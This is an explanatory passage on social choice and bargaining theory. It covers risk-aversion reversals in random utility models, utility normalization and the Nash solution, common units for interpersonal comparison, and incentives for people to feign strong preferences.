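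Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, show that estimating each person's noise separately doesn't solve the problem. In their example, Anne has a risk aversion *ω* of 0.8, while Bob has an *ω* of 0.3 and noisier choices. Offered $10 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $16, Anne takes the certain amount 65% of the time and Bob 62%. If we triple all the amounts, the model predicts 69% for Anne and 74% for Bob, so Bob chooses more cautiously even though he is less risk averse. They prove that such reversals occur with the standard utility functions even if noise also varies smoothly between questions. They recommend functions that avoid these reversals, such as mixtures of two standard ones.

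Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that some of this criticism goes too far, because a more risk-averse person need not always choose the safer option more often. When both options are risky, the more risk-averse of two people may pay less to swap the riskier option for the safer one, even when choosing without noise. Keffert and Schweizer show that some models based on *certainty equivalents*, the sure amounts people consider as good as a gamble, meet a weaker requirement. Sung and Wincelberg prove that certainty equivalents don't remove reversals under the stricter requirement. The dispute is therefore partly about whether greater risk aversion must mean a stronger preference for the safer option.

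### Proposals for a common unit

Researchers can also create a common unit by giving everyone's utilities the same range, rather than by counting just-noticeable differences equally or assuming that equal response times mean equal strength of preference. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, sets each person's disagreement outcome to 0 and best option to 1, then adds the results. Option X gets 1 + 0.33 = 1.33, and option Y gets 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. Each person's noise scale cancels, as it does in Nash's solution.

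However, the result can depend on options that nobody chooses. Suppose Leo and Mia find a third apartment, worth 9 to Mia and nothing to Leo. Mia's normalized utilities fall to 0.11 for X and 0.33 for Y. X now has the highest total, 1.11, compared with 1 for the third apartment and 0.73 for Y. Y still wins under Nash's solution, because the third apartment's product is 0. Normalization also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, even if one person would be homeless without a deal and the other would barely notice.

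Peitler objects that Nash's solution can require a lottery. If Leo and Mia can randomize, they get the highest product, 7.04, by taking X with probability 5/12 and Y otherwise. But an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility can't prefer a lottery to both of its possible results. One could defend the lottery as fair because it gives each person a chance. Peitler replies that people may value a public coin toss as a procedure, but that this doesn't give an arbitrator a reason to toss a coin in secret.

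In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) derive comparability between people's utilities from a shared unit of measurement. In the simplest case, everyone's utility is an amount of money plus a value for everything else, so an extra dollar adds one unit for each person. They extend this to any rule for changing one social state into another. The rule is a common unit if applying *t* units of it always raises everyone's utility by *t*. They prove that a planner who relies only on such comparisons, treats people equally and otherwise satisfies Arrow's conditions must add the utilities.

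For people who maximize expected utility and agree on the best and worst outcomes, three familiar formulas correspond to different units.

| Common unit | Resulting formula |
|---|---|
| Moving a fixed amount of probability between outcomes in a way that benefits everyone | Weighted sum of utilities |
| Moving a fixed amount of probability from the worst outcome to the best | Sum of utilities with equal ranges |
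| Multiplying the probabilities of all outcomes except the worst by a fixed factor | Nash product |

The Nash product belongs here because multiplying a person's expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, by a fixed factor doesn't change which option has the highest product. It adds the same amount to the logarithm of that person's utility for every option, and the option with the highest sum of logarithms also has the highest product. If people's preferences are varied enough, these units and combinations of them are the only ones possible.

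Different units can lead to opposite decisions. If the unit is a shift in probability from no deal to X, it is worth 5 to Leo for every 1 to Mia, so the planner divides Leo's utilities by 5. The totals are then 2 for X and 3.4 for Y. If the unit is a shift from no deal to Y instead, the planner divides Leo's utilities by 2 and Mia's by 3, and the totals are 2.83 for X and 2 for Y. Both shifts benefit both people, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between them requires further economic or moral arguments.

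A common unit may not exist. For example, if Leo and Mia had to take one of the two apartments, every change in the odds would help one and hurt the other. Caradonna and Raines show when a planner can consistently treat utilities as having a common unit, but they don't claim that their utilities measure how people feel. Each person's noise scale cancels under any of the three units in the table, but the planner still needs utilities that describe choices under risk.

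### Incentives to feign strong preferences

Hall, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Fair Selection of Generalized Nash Equilibria*, point out that stronger assumptions about comparability make decisions more sensitive to misreporting. They give the example of drivers who share a limited supply of electricity for charging. One driver's costs may count three times as much because that driver's need is more urgent, but this is desirable only if the factor of three is accurate.

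If consistent choices get more weight, people can gain by feigning consistency. Suppose the noise scale is 1, Leo picks X over Y 95% of the time, and Mia picks Y over X 88% of the time. The inferred utility differences are about 3 for Leo and 2 for Mia, so X has the higher sum. If Mia instead picks Y 99% of the time, her inferred difference rises to 4.6 and Y has the higher sum. Leo can respond by never picking Y. Once both always give the same answer, the sizes of their inferred preferences depend on the analyst's assumptions. Speed is just as easy to feign, because someone who knows which option she wants can answer immediately.

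Under Nash's solution, people gain nothing by exaggerating all their preferences in the same proportion, but they can still gain by distorting the preferences' relative sizes. Leo's true gain from Y is 2, so he would be expected to choose it over his current home 88% of the time. If he chooses it only 62% of the time, his inferred gain falls to 0.5, and X has the higher product of gains, 5 against 1.5.

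Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analyzed such behavior as a game in which two people divide goods and each chooses which utility function to report. If they are dividing only money and can't claim to enjoy risk, each does best under Nash's solution by claiming to be risk-neutral. In the earlier example, the person with an *ω* of 0.66 would get $50 instead of $25.

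Zhong and colleagues assume that people don't answer strategically. They cite later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues showing that methods like theirs don't always make honesty the best strategy. Paid annotators who judge responses for strangers may have little reason to lie, but people have a reason to lie when their own interests depend on the inferred utilities.
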